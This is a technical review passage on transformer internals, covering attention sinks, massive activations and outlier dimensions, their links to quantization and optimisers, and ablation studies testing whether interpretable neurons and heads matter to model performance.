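$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

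All three models performed equally well, but the third had no massive activations. The extra token in the second model didn't prevent them, presumably because the model still had to give that token a suitable key and value through the residual stream.

The experiment shows that a small model doesn't develop massive activations if its heads have somewhere else to put their attention, but not that the constant itself helps. If heads only need to switch off, a $\mathbf{v}'$ of zero would work just as well, and the short value vectors of real sinks suggest that many heads add little when they attend to a sink. Some heads may use a sink as a bias and others may use it to switch off.

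Sun, Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Other researchers had given these models registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, and suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. In the largest model with registers that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the massive activations were in one of the four registers. Replacing all the registers with their averages at every layer left the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, at 87.0%. In three smaller models, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Registers therefore act mainly as constants, at least for classification.

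### Less mixing between tokens

Attention replaces part of each token's information with an average over other tokens. If this happens in dozens of layers, the tokens' vectors may become too similar to be useful, a problem known as over-mixing. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent this because sink tokens have short value vectors, so a head that attends to one mixes in very little.

In one of their tests, they changed a word in the input to Gemma 7B and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread more when they left out the token that normally opens the text. Their theory predicts this, but the model always had that token in training, so some of the extra spreading may have occurred because leaving it out damaged the model. Owen and colleagues found that leaving out this token badly damages a related model, Gemma-2-9B.

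The residual stream also limits mixing, because each block adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. In a simplified calculation for GPT-2, Li found that the differences between positions did not collapse once the calculation included the residual stream.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model whose loss counted only predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096. Its sink ratio was 13.0%, compared with 46.0% when the loss included earlier positions, and perplexity was 10.1 in both cases. One might have expected training for long contexts to produce more sinks, because the risk of over-mixing should grow with the number of tokens a model averages over.

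They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by letting them ignore distant ones. This overlaps with Barbero and colleagues' explanation, since a head that ignores distant tokens also mixes less information across tokens. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long texts make sinks necessary.

### Compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to another puzzle. In the middle layers of many models, the token vectors seem to lie mostly along one direction, as if the model had compressed them. To measure this, one stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which show how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The paper's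 theorem implies that the main direction's share of the total is at least

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

If a token has spikes of 2,500 and −1,500, $M$ is about 8.5 million. If a thousand other tokens each have 4,096 values of 0.2, $R$ is about 164,000. The main direction therefore accounts for at least 98% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. In Llama-3-8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. An entropy measure of how widely the vectors spread over different directions normally falls to 0.02, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 after the removal. The share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations form in more than one stage, and the researchers had to remove every stage to eliminate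 the compression.

They use this to divide a model's work into three phases. Roughly the first fifth of the layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers compress it and largely stop mixing, and the last 15% prepare the prediction. They suggest this is why middle layers give the best vectors for tasks such as comparing texts, while generating text requires all the layers.

However, the theorem's bound holds even if the other thousand tokens keep exactly the same vectors they had before the spike formed. One very long row is enough to lower the entropy of the whole matrix, so the measure can indicate strong compression even when the model hasn't compressed any information about the other tokens. To show that it had, one would have to exclude the sink and measure the remaining vectors. The ablation shows that massive activations cause the low entropy, but not that low entropy is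 useful.

### Resistance to small changes

Fahradyan and colleagues think massive activations make a network's output more stable. A ReLU neuron is off when its weighted input is negative and on when it is positive. A small change to the input can flip the neuron only if the input lies close to the boundary between the two. For a neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$, the distance to the boundary is

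$$\frac{|\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

Fahradyan and colleagues proved that a large enough value in one channel prevents small input changes from flipping any neuron in a fully connected network, provided that each neuron gives enough weight to that channel. For example, the input (0.5, −0.3) is only 0.06 from the boundary of a neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.8, and no small change can move the input across the boundary.

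They also zeroed the largest activations in three transformers. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same when an attacker makes small input changes chosen to do the most harm.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
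| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Zeroing the largest activations reduced consistency in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, and a damaged model can have unstable predictions for many reasons. Fahradyan and colleagues didn't try mean ablation, so it is unclear whether stability depends on a constant. This matters because large activations aren't always constants. In their network for recognising handwritten digits, different digits produced large activations in different positions. Even the intact Pythia-160M was hardly robust, since the attack changed over 93% of its predictions.

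It is also unclear how far the theory applies to language models, because it leaves out attention and normalisation, as Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge. Normalisation caps the length of the vector that reaches each neuron, so a growing spike can't keep pushing that vector further from the boundaries. Normalisation does shrink small changes in the other channels, but only at tokens with a spike. Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations at every token in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Their theory requires this, because a language model makes a prediction at each token. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at only one or two tokens, so they can't directly stabilise the predictions at the other tokens.

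### Smaller gradients during training

The purposes above all concern a model that is running. Massive activations might instead be useful while a model is learning. McClendon and colleagues build on a proposal of this kind by Chen and colleagues. During training, an algorithm computes gradients, which show how the loss would respond to small changes in each value. When many later tokens attend to a sink, their gradients add up there and could become too large. The normalisation before the next block limits them:

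$$\|\mathbf{g}_x\| \le \frac{g_{\max}\,\|\mathbf{g}_y\|}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_y$ is the gradient at the normalisation's output, $\mathbf{g}_x$ is the gradient at its input $\mathbf{x}$, and $g_{\max}$ is the largest gain. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the spikes would lower this limit by a factor of about 230.

On this account, the sink comes first and the massive activation develops in response. Chen and colleagues tested this by weakening the gradients that pass through the value vectors, and found that the massive activations shrank while the sinks remained.

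McClendon and colleagues checked the relationship in a 51-million-parameter model by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever channel they removed. The gradient therefore depends on the overall size of the token's vector, not on any particular channel. The limit determines how large a vector must be to keep gradients small, but it doesn't explain why a few channels supply nearly all of that size.

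It is also unclear whether a few channels must account for most of the sink token's squared length from the start. In Pythia-410M, the three largest channels made up 55% of it at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. This increase came long after the sink had formed.

### What a trained model depends on

If massive activations serve mainly to control gradients, a trained model no longer needs them for that purpose. It may still collapse without them, because its other weights adapted to their presence during training. Ablation can show that a particular trained model needs a component, but finding out whether a model could perform well without it requires training one that never had it.

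Li's experiments address the first question. In each of three models, Li held the three channels with the largest activations at zero or at their median, at every token and after every layer.

| Model | Attention to first token, before and after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5%, 4.9% | 3.2, 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 54.7%, 55.0% | 3.8, 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0%, 71.3% | 3.4, 9.2 |

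Doing the same to three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. Replacing the massive activations in Llama-3-8B nearly eliminated the sink, and the attention it had received spread over many tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the sinks remained but the models still broke down. Losing the sink therefore can't explain the damage in these two models. Either their massive activations matter in some other way, or the replacement values mislead later layers, which is called spoofing. Spoofing clearly contributes in Llama-3-8B, because its loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens.

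Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses the root-mean-square normalisation described earlier, whereas the other two use an older normalisation that also subtracts the average, and the models encode word order differently. Three models that differ in many ways are too few to determine which feature is responsible, and Li used only eight short texts.

Independent evidence suggests that sinks don't all work the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models, which add a learned constant to every query and a learned vector for each position. Each part it identifies is missing from some other models that still have sinks, so none of the parts is essential to sinks in general.

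The results for Pythia-410M also partly conflict. McClendon and colleagues ablated its top three channels at step 16,000 of training, and attention to the sink fell by 0.08. Ablating any one of them alone lowered it by at most 0.015, so the channels can partly compensate for one another. Li clamped what appear to be the same three channels in the finished model, and attention to the first token rose. The model may have changed between step 16,000 and the end of training, or the difference may come from the method, since Li altered the channels at all tokens and layers.

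### What a newly trained model depends on

To address the second question, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
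| The same, with only queries and keys normalised before attention | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that squashes each channel separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the third model, no activation reaches the usual threshold for a massive activation, yet the model predicts text as well as the standard one and has almost as many sinks. The last model has few sinks but an activation ten times as large as the standard model's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore regard the usual overlap between massive activations and sinks as a by-product of the standard architecture, which lets large values build up in the residual stream and then turns them into near-constant inputs. Models use these inputs to form sinks, but they can also form sinks in other ways.

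This is strong evidence against the claim that any good language model needs massive activations. It is also evidence against the idea that compression is beneficial in itself. If ordinary values in the third model are still around 0.2, an activation of 92 would make up only about 5% of the matrix in the earlier example.

But perplexity is a limited test, as removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts showed. The retrained models might differ in robustness or in long chains of reasoning even if their perplexity is the same. They are also much smaller than today's leading models and had far less training text.

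Sinks, too, turn out to be replaceable. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned number, so the head can switch off without sending its attention anywhere in particular. The gate takes over the role of $1-p$ in the formula for a head with a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several kinds:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per head, computed from the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
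| One per channel, computed from the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One for all heads, computed from the token's current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Computed from the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Computed from the token's original embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks nearly vanished only when each head or channel had its own gate that depended on the token's current vector, which reflects the preceding text. A fixed gate made little difference, although it can scale a head's output just as well. So the sinks mostly let the model turn individual heads up or down according to context.

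A sink can also add the same vector at every position, and a gate doesn't obviously replace that use. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* tests this by giving models both gates and a separate pathway for shared information. The combination left fewer broadcast-like sinks than gates alone, and probes recovered detailed information from the models' internal values more accurately.

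## What do outlier dimensions encode?

Researchers first studied outlier dimensions, the channels that are unusually large at many tokens, because they interfere with quantization. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run models using whole numbers between −127 and 127. The usual method divides the largest absolute value by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every value to a multiple of that step. If an outlier of 60 is the largest value, the step is about 0.47, and any value with magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero.

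Dettmers and colleagues call a channel an outlier dimension if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because handling values of that magnitude or more separately was enough to prevent the loss of accuracy. They chose the other two thresholds because these left their smallest model with exactly one outlier dimension. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels.

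A channel with massive activations does not qualify as an outlier dimension under this test because it is large at too few tokens. Using nearly the same thresholds, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 25 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-13B, compared with ten in the 7B model. Again, none was a massive-activation channel.

### What happens when they are removed

Dettmers and colleagues set every outlier dimension to zero, at most seven per model. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed seven random dimensions. In a separate test, they zeroed the outlier dimensions only at the input to attention, one layer at a time, so that errors couldn't build up. The largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average. Zeroing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3%.

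Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, had already found a similar weakness in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation that has a learned gain $\gamma_k$ and a learned bias $\beta_k$ for every channel $k$:

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's vector. Setting $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ to zero makes the channel zero at every token. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for channels whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, channels 308 and 381. Disabling them in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, or about 0.00004%.

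The table shows the loss on masked words in WikiText. The random channels are equal in number to the outlier dimensions. (For BERT-large and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the criteria were slightly looser.)

| Model | Intact | Random channels disabled | Outlier dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

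RoBERTa's increase is equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600.

The size of the parameters alone doesn't explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest gains in any layer of BERT-base, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest biases instead raised it to 3.42. Disabling the same two channels in every layer did more harm.

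The rest of the network can largely replace these channels if it trains without them. Disabling both after BERT had learned MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, compared with only 1.4 points when they were disabled before it learned the task.

All these experiments used zero ablation, so they can't separate lost information from spoofing.

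### Token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, compared the size of BERT's two outlier channels at each token of a WikiText sample with how often that token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for both channels than for random ones.

For channel 381, the correlation with frequency was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also did the most harm. For channel 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers, but disabling the channel did more harm to word prediction in the late ones. Frequency is therefore a poor explanation of why BERT depends on channel 308.

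The two channels also affect attention. In layer 10 of the intact model, many heads attend from every token to the same few special markers and punctuation marks, much as later models do with attention sinks. This pattern vanished in one example when Puccetti and colleagues disabled both channels. Perhaps the channels help BERT mark very common tokens as places to send spare attention, although the experiment doesn't show how.

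To find out whether frequency causes outlier dimensions, they trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text and tested them on MNLI.

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A separator marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| A separator after every sentence, with many common words replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

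The third model fits the frequency account, because evening out the word frequencies nearly eliminated its dependence on any one channel. But replacing words also scrambled the text and made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result. They did not train a control model on text that was equally scrambled but kept its original word frequencies.

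The second model fits the account less well. It saw about a tenth as many separators, which had been among the most common tokens, yet it depended more on its outlier dimension. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that it relied heavily on this dimension because it had no other outlier dimensions.

A vision transformer also had outlier dimensions, and disabling two channels lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Images have no words, so word frequency can't be the cause in this model.

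### Task labels in a single channel

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible labels, such as whether a film review is positive. They then tried to recover the label from the one channel that varied most across sentences. If $x$ is that channel's value and $\mu$ its average over 500 training sentences, their rule is

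$$\text{label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > \mu + \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried 201 values of $\epsilon$, in both directions, and kept the rule that performed best on the training data. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks.

| Model | Full model | One channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
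| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions encode task knowledge in the first four models, but that the channel is insufficient for most tasks in the other four. The division isn't sharp, since Pythia-410M loses 9.7 points on average and Pythia-70M loses 10.4, and Pythia-410M's channel did no better than guessing on one task.

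One of GPT-2's 768 channels predicts the label nearly as accurately as all of them together. This is evidence of decodability, the second of Huang's five rungs, in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce different final vectors for the two labels, so a channel may vary a lot because it has come to reflect the label. Channels with higher variance generally gave higher accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation.

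The three most variable channels in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have encoded the task labels in channels that were already unusual. But the labels can't explain why the original model depended on those channels before it learned the tasks. Rudman and colleagues selected only channels whose variance was at least five times the average, which excludes channels that are always large but hardly vary.

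### A constant preference for common words

The most complete account concerns the last layer, whose output the model turns directly into scores for the next token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a last-layer channel as an outlier dimension if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Most of these channels aren't outliers in earlier layers.

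They set the channels to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was right and how many different tokens it predicted across all the passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before and after | Different tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0%, 34.3% | 7,504, 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6%, 41.9% | 6,334, 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 8,034, 12,030 |
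| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1%, 41.0% | 8,317, 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9%, 32.2% | 8,171, 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 7,911, 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 8,229, 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 8,029, 1,821 |

Zeroing equally many random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

In the first five models, the ablation made predictions less accurate and more varied, as if the outlier dimensions had been steering the model towards a small set of words. Macocco and colleagues then zeroed everything except the outlier dimensions. Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random dimensions instead.

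The last step of the model is simple enough to show how this works. Apart from any constant, a token's logit is a sum over channels, so one can split it exactly into two parts:

$$\text{logit}(t) = \sum_{k \in O} u_{t,k}\,h_k + \sum_{k \notin O} u_{t,k}\,h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the value of channel $k$, $u_{t,k}$ is the weight from that channel to token $t$, and $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. When Pythia-12B predicts one of the favoured words, its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 channels together.

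The model keeps this boost on even when a common word would be wrong. In passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", enough to multiply its odds by about 150 against a word that gets no boost. The model still predicted "States" because the other dimensions favoured it even more strongly. The outlier dimensions therefore provide a nearly constant preference for common words, which the rest of the vector overrides when the context calls for something else. If this is right, replacing the outlier dimensions with their averages should do little harm, which would be easy to test.

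Pythia-12B favored frequent words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. After 500 training steps, it had only one outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often. Many outlier dimensions appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and by step 16,000 zeroing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Training seems to have moved the existing preference into a few dedicated dimensions.

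The account doesn't fit the last three models in the table. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the favoured words nearly cancel out, and zeroing those dimensions does almost no harm. In StableLM-2-12B, zeroing them caused the largest drop in accuracy of all eight models, but made the predictions much less varied. Nobody has explained what the outlier dimensions do in this model, though they are critical to it.

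Macocco and colleagues note that their main result is the opposite of Puccetti and colleagues' finding that BERT predicted common words more often without its outlier dimensions. They suggest that the type of model or the selection criteria may explain the difference. The location of the ablation also matters. Disabling channels throughout BERT disrupts every later layer, and this general damage may favour common words, as in Llama-7B without its super weight. Zeroing channels after the last layer removes only their direct contribution to the logits. Both results can be right because the channels and interventions differ.

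### Why the large values line up with channels

None of these accounts explains why the large values are in particular channels. Because a transformer works equally well in rotated coordinates, one would expect a strong signal to spread over all the channels. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a 200-million-parameter model by measuring kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher if a few values are extreme. It was far above 3 in the intact model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

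They then tested possible causes one at a time. Training a model with a single normalisation gain for all channels didn't reduce the outliers. Rotating this model after training hardly changed its loss, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on rounding errors. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but their residual streams had no outlier channels.

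By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the most common training algorithm. Adam changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Every weight has its own divisor, so the result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and reverses the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation. Adam gives a different one.

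He, Noci and colleagues (2024) directly tested the optimiser's effect on outliers in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. The optimiser SOAP applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates, which it learns during training. In models with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, on a scale where 1 means all channels are equally large. Perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. After 8-bit quantisation, perplexity was 59.0 with Adam and 16.4 with SOAP.

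Normalisation also contributes. He et al. found outliers with every kind of normalisation they tried, even one without learned gains, but far fewer when they removed the usual normalisation before each block and stabilised training in other ways. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis stayed below 10 without this normalisation and exceeded 600 with it, while the loss was about the same. They suggest that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalisation and Adam.

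### Models trained without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without outliers appearing. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, for everything except the token embeddings. They also gave each normalisation a single gain and added a matrix that spreads large embedding values over many channels.

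In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, they compared this recipe with others. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Average score on ten tests | Score after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Changing the optimiser was not enough to remove the outliers, since excess kurtosis was still 361 even when Muon was used for the embeddings as well. The outlier-free model kept its attention sinks, which fits the retraining experiments that separated sinks from massive activations.

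Other researchers penalise large values during training. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that a 4-bit, billion-parameter model performs competitively with its 16-bit counterpart. *TWEO* describes a loss term that reduces extreme values from over 10,000 to under 20.

Most developers still use Adam or a close variant, although *MUON+* (2026) reports that production systems such as Kimi and GLM now use Muon. Outliers also remain a practical problem, and *OffQ* (2026) describes them as an obstacle to reliable 4-bit quantization.

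### How much of this is an explanation?

Outlier channels can be removed without removing their function. *QuaRot* (2024) applies a rotation to a trained model and adjusts the weights so that its output stays the same. A value of 60 in one of 4,096 channels becomes about 0.94, positive or negative, in every channel. The rotated model has no outlier dimensions, but it performs the same calculation and depends on the same direction in the residual stream.

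The same could be true of models trained without outliers. Low kurtosis means that no channel stands out, but a constant preference for common words could still exist along a direction spread across thousands of channels. Searching for such a direction in Park and colleagues' model would show whether training had removed the function or only spread it out.

The evidence about training therefore explains fairly well why large values collect in single channels, but it explains little about what those values are for. Macocco and colleagues explain their function in the last layer of five models, with a mechanism that reaches the top of Huang's scale and accounts for accuracy losses of 5 to 18 points. Removing outlier dimensions throughout a network causes a much larger collapse, and the evidence on why is limited to a correlation with token frequency and an effect on attention. Mean ablation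 of those channels would at least show whether later layers depend on the channels' variation or only on their average.

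## Are the important heads and neurons the ones researchers can explain?

Researchers tend to study components whose behaviour looks meaningful, such as a neuron that responds to dogs or a head that attends to place names. If a network depended mostly on these, the components researchers can't explain would matter little. Several groups have tested this by removing meaningful-looking components and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

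### Selective neurons in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied networks that classify images. They scored each unit by how strongly it favours one class. (A unit is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, one filter's responses across the whole image.)

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

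Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

They then zero-ablated each unit and compared the increase in loss with the unit's selectivity. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship.

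Morcos and colleagues chose zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in these networks, the reverse of what happens with massive activations. Mean ablation likely did more damage because ReLU sets a unit to exactly zero whenever its input is negative, so later layers often receive zero and may rarely receive the average.

However, overall loss can hide what a specialised unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet, an older image classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops come to about 0.1 points.

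For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. The largest of 365 class accuracy drops would usually be above zero by chance, but the affected classes also matched what the units respond to. For example, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weaker link between selectivity and the largest drop for any class, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

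Ranking components by overall damage favours those with no specific function. A component that the model needs for every input will rank above one that has a recognisable function on a few inputs, even if the second is essential to that function.

As with massive activations, finding out whether a network needs selective units at all requires training one without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

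$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. Another network kept its accuracy when its selectivity fell to 40% of the usual level, and lost only about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. The penalised networks also didn't seem to have moved their selectivity into combinations of units.

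The evidence from language models is mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, one group found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Another group removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a review is positive, and saw no clear effect on performance.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a stricter test. If single selective neurons matter, ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it further. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, ablating the direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons does. Zhou and colleagues' result for the bed unit fits part of the first prediction, because the classes that lost accuracy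 when the unit was ablated were the ones that contain beds.

### Heads that look meaningful but make no difference

In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues studied 64 attention heads in a model that summarises news articles. Half the heads were in the part that reads the article and half in the part that consults it while writing the summary. One head attended mainly to place names, and several nearly always attended to a neighbouring word.

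Researchers switched off one attention head at a time in a summarization model and scored 1,000 summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Only one head made a significant difference, and the model's developers had explicitly trained that head to copy words from the article. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for every active head. This shut off 34 of the 64 heads, including one associated with place names, and the model's score barely changed (38.76 before, 38.67 after).

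With fewer heads left, six now made a significant difference. Most of these attended to words at a fixed distance, which is also easy to describe. So some interpretable heads matter, but not all do. ROUGE-1 may also have missed an effect of removing the place-name head. If only a few place names were spoiled, most of the words in the summaries would still match the reference summaries.

Baan and colleagues also tried a version of the model whose heads could give words a weight of exactly zero. Training shut off 43 heads. Ten heads survived in the part of the model that reads the article, and one of them attended almost exclusively to the word "the", a pattern with no obvious use in summarising. This head resembles an attention sink, but the researchers didn't test whether it was one.

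### "Regulatory" heads in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026) reports in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* that removing heads with an apparent biological meaning from Geneformer did less harm than removing random ones. Geneformer is a transformer that takes the genes active in a cell as its tokens. Some biologists read its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which others.

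Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. The test was to predict which genes change their activity when an experimenter suppresses a given gene. The score, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The intact model scored 0.704. Zero-ablating the 20 top-ranked heads lowered the score to 0.703, and zero-ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.701. Neither change was statistically significant. Zero-ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a very small but statistically significant drop (p < 10⁻⁸).

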